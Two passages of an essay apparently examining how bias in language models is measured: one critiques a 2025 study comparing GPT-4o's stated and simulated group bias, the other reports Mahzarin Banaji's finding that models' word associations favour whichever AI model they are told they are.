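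*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports a much larger gap between words and conduct. On a scale where 0 means no difference between social groups, GPT-4o scored 0.083 when the researchers asked it directly and 0.549 when it made decisions as simulated people from those groups. But the second score measures how differently the simulated people behaved. A novelist who makes her conservative and liberal characters act differently shows her beliefs, possibly mistaken, about how such people behave, not whom she would treat unfairly. A better test of whether the model itself discriminates would have it choose between job applicants who differ only in their social group.

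The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji and her colleagues found that a language model's preference among AI models depends on which model it has been told it is. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, she describes asking GPT, Gemini and Claude to pair positive and negative words with the names of AI models. Each favoured its own name and gave words such as "war" and "hate" to a competitor. The preference disappeared in a version without the line of text that told the model which model it was, and returned when the researchers added that line. When they told a model that it was one of its competitors, it favoured the competitor's name. The preference changed as soon as the model received new information, unlike a visitor's fear on the glass walkway.
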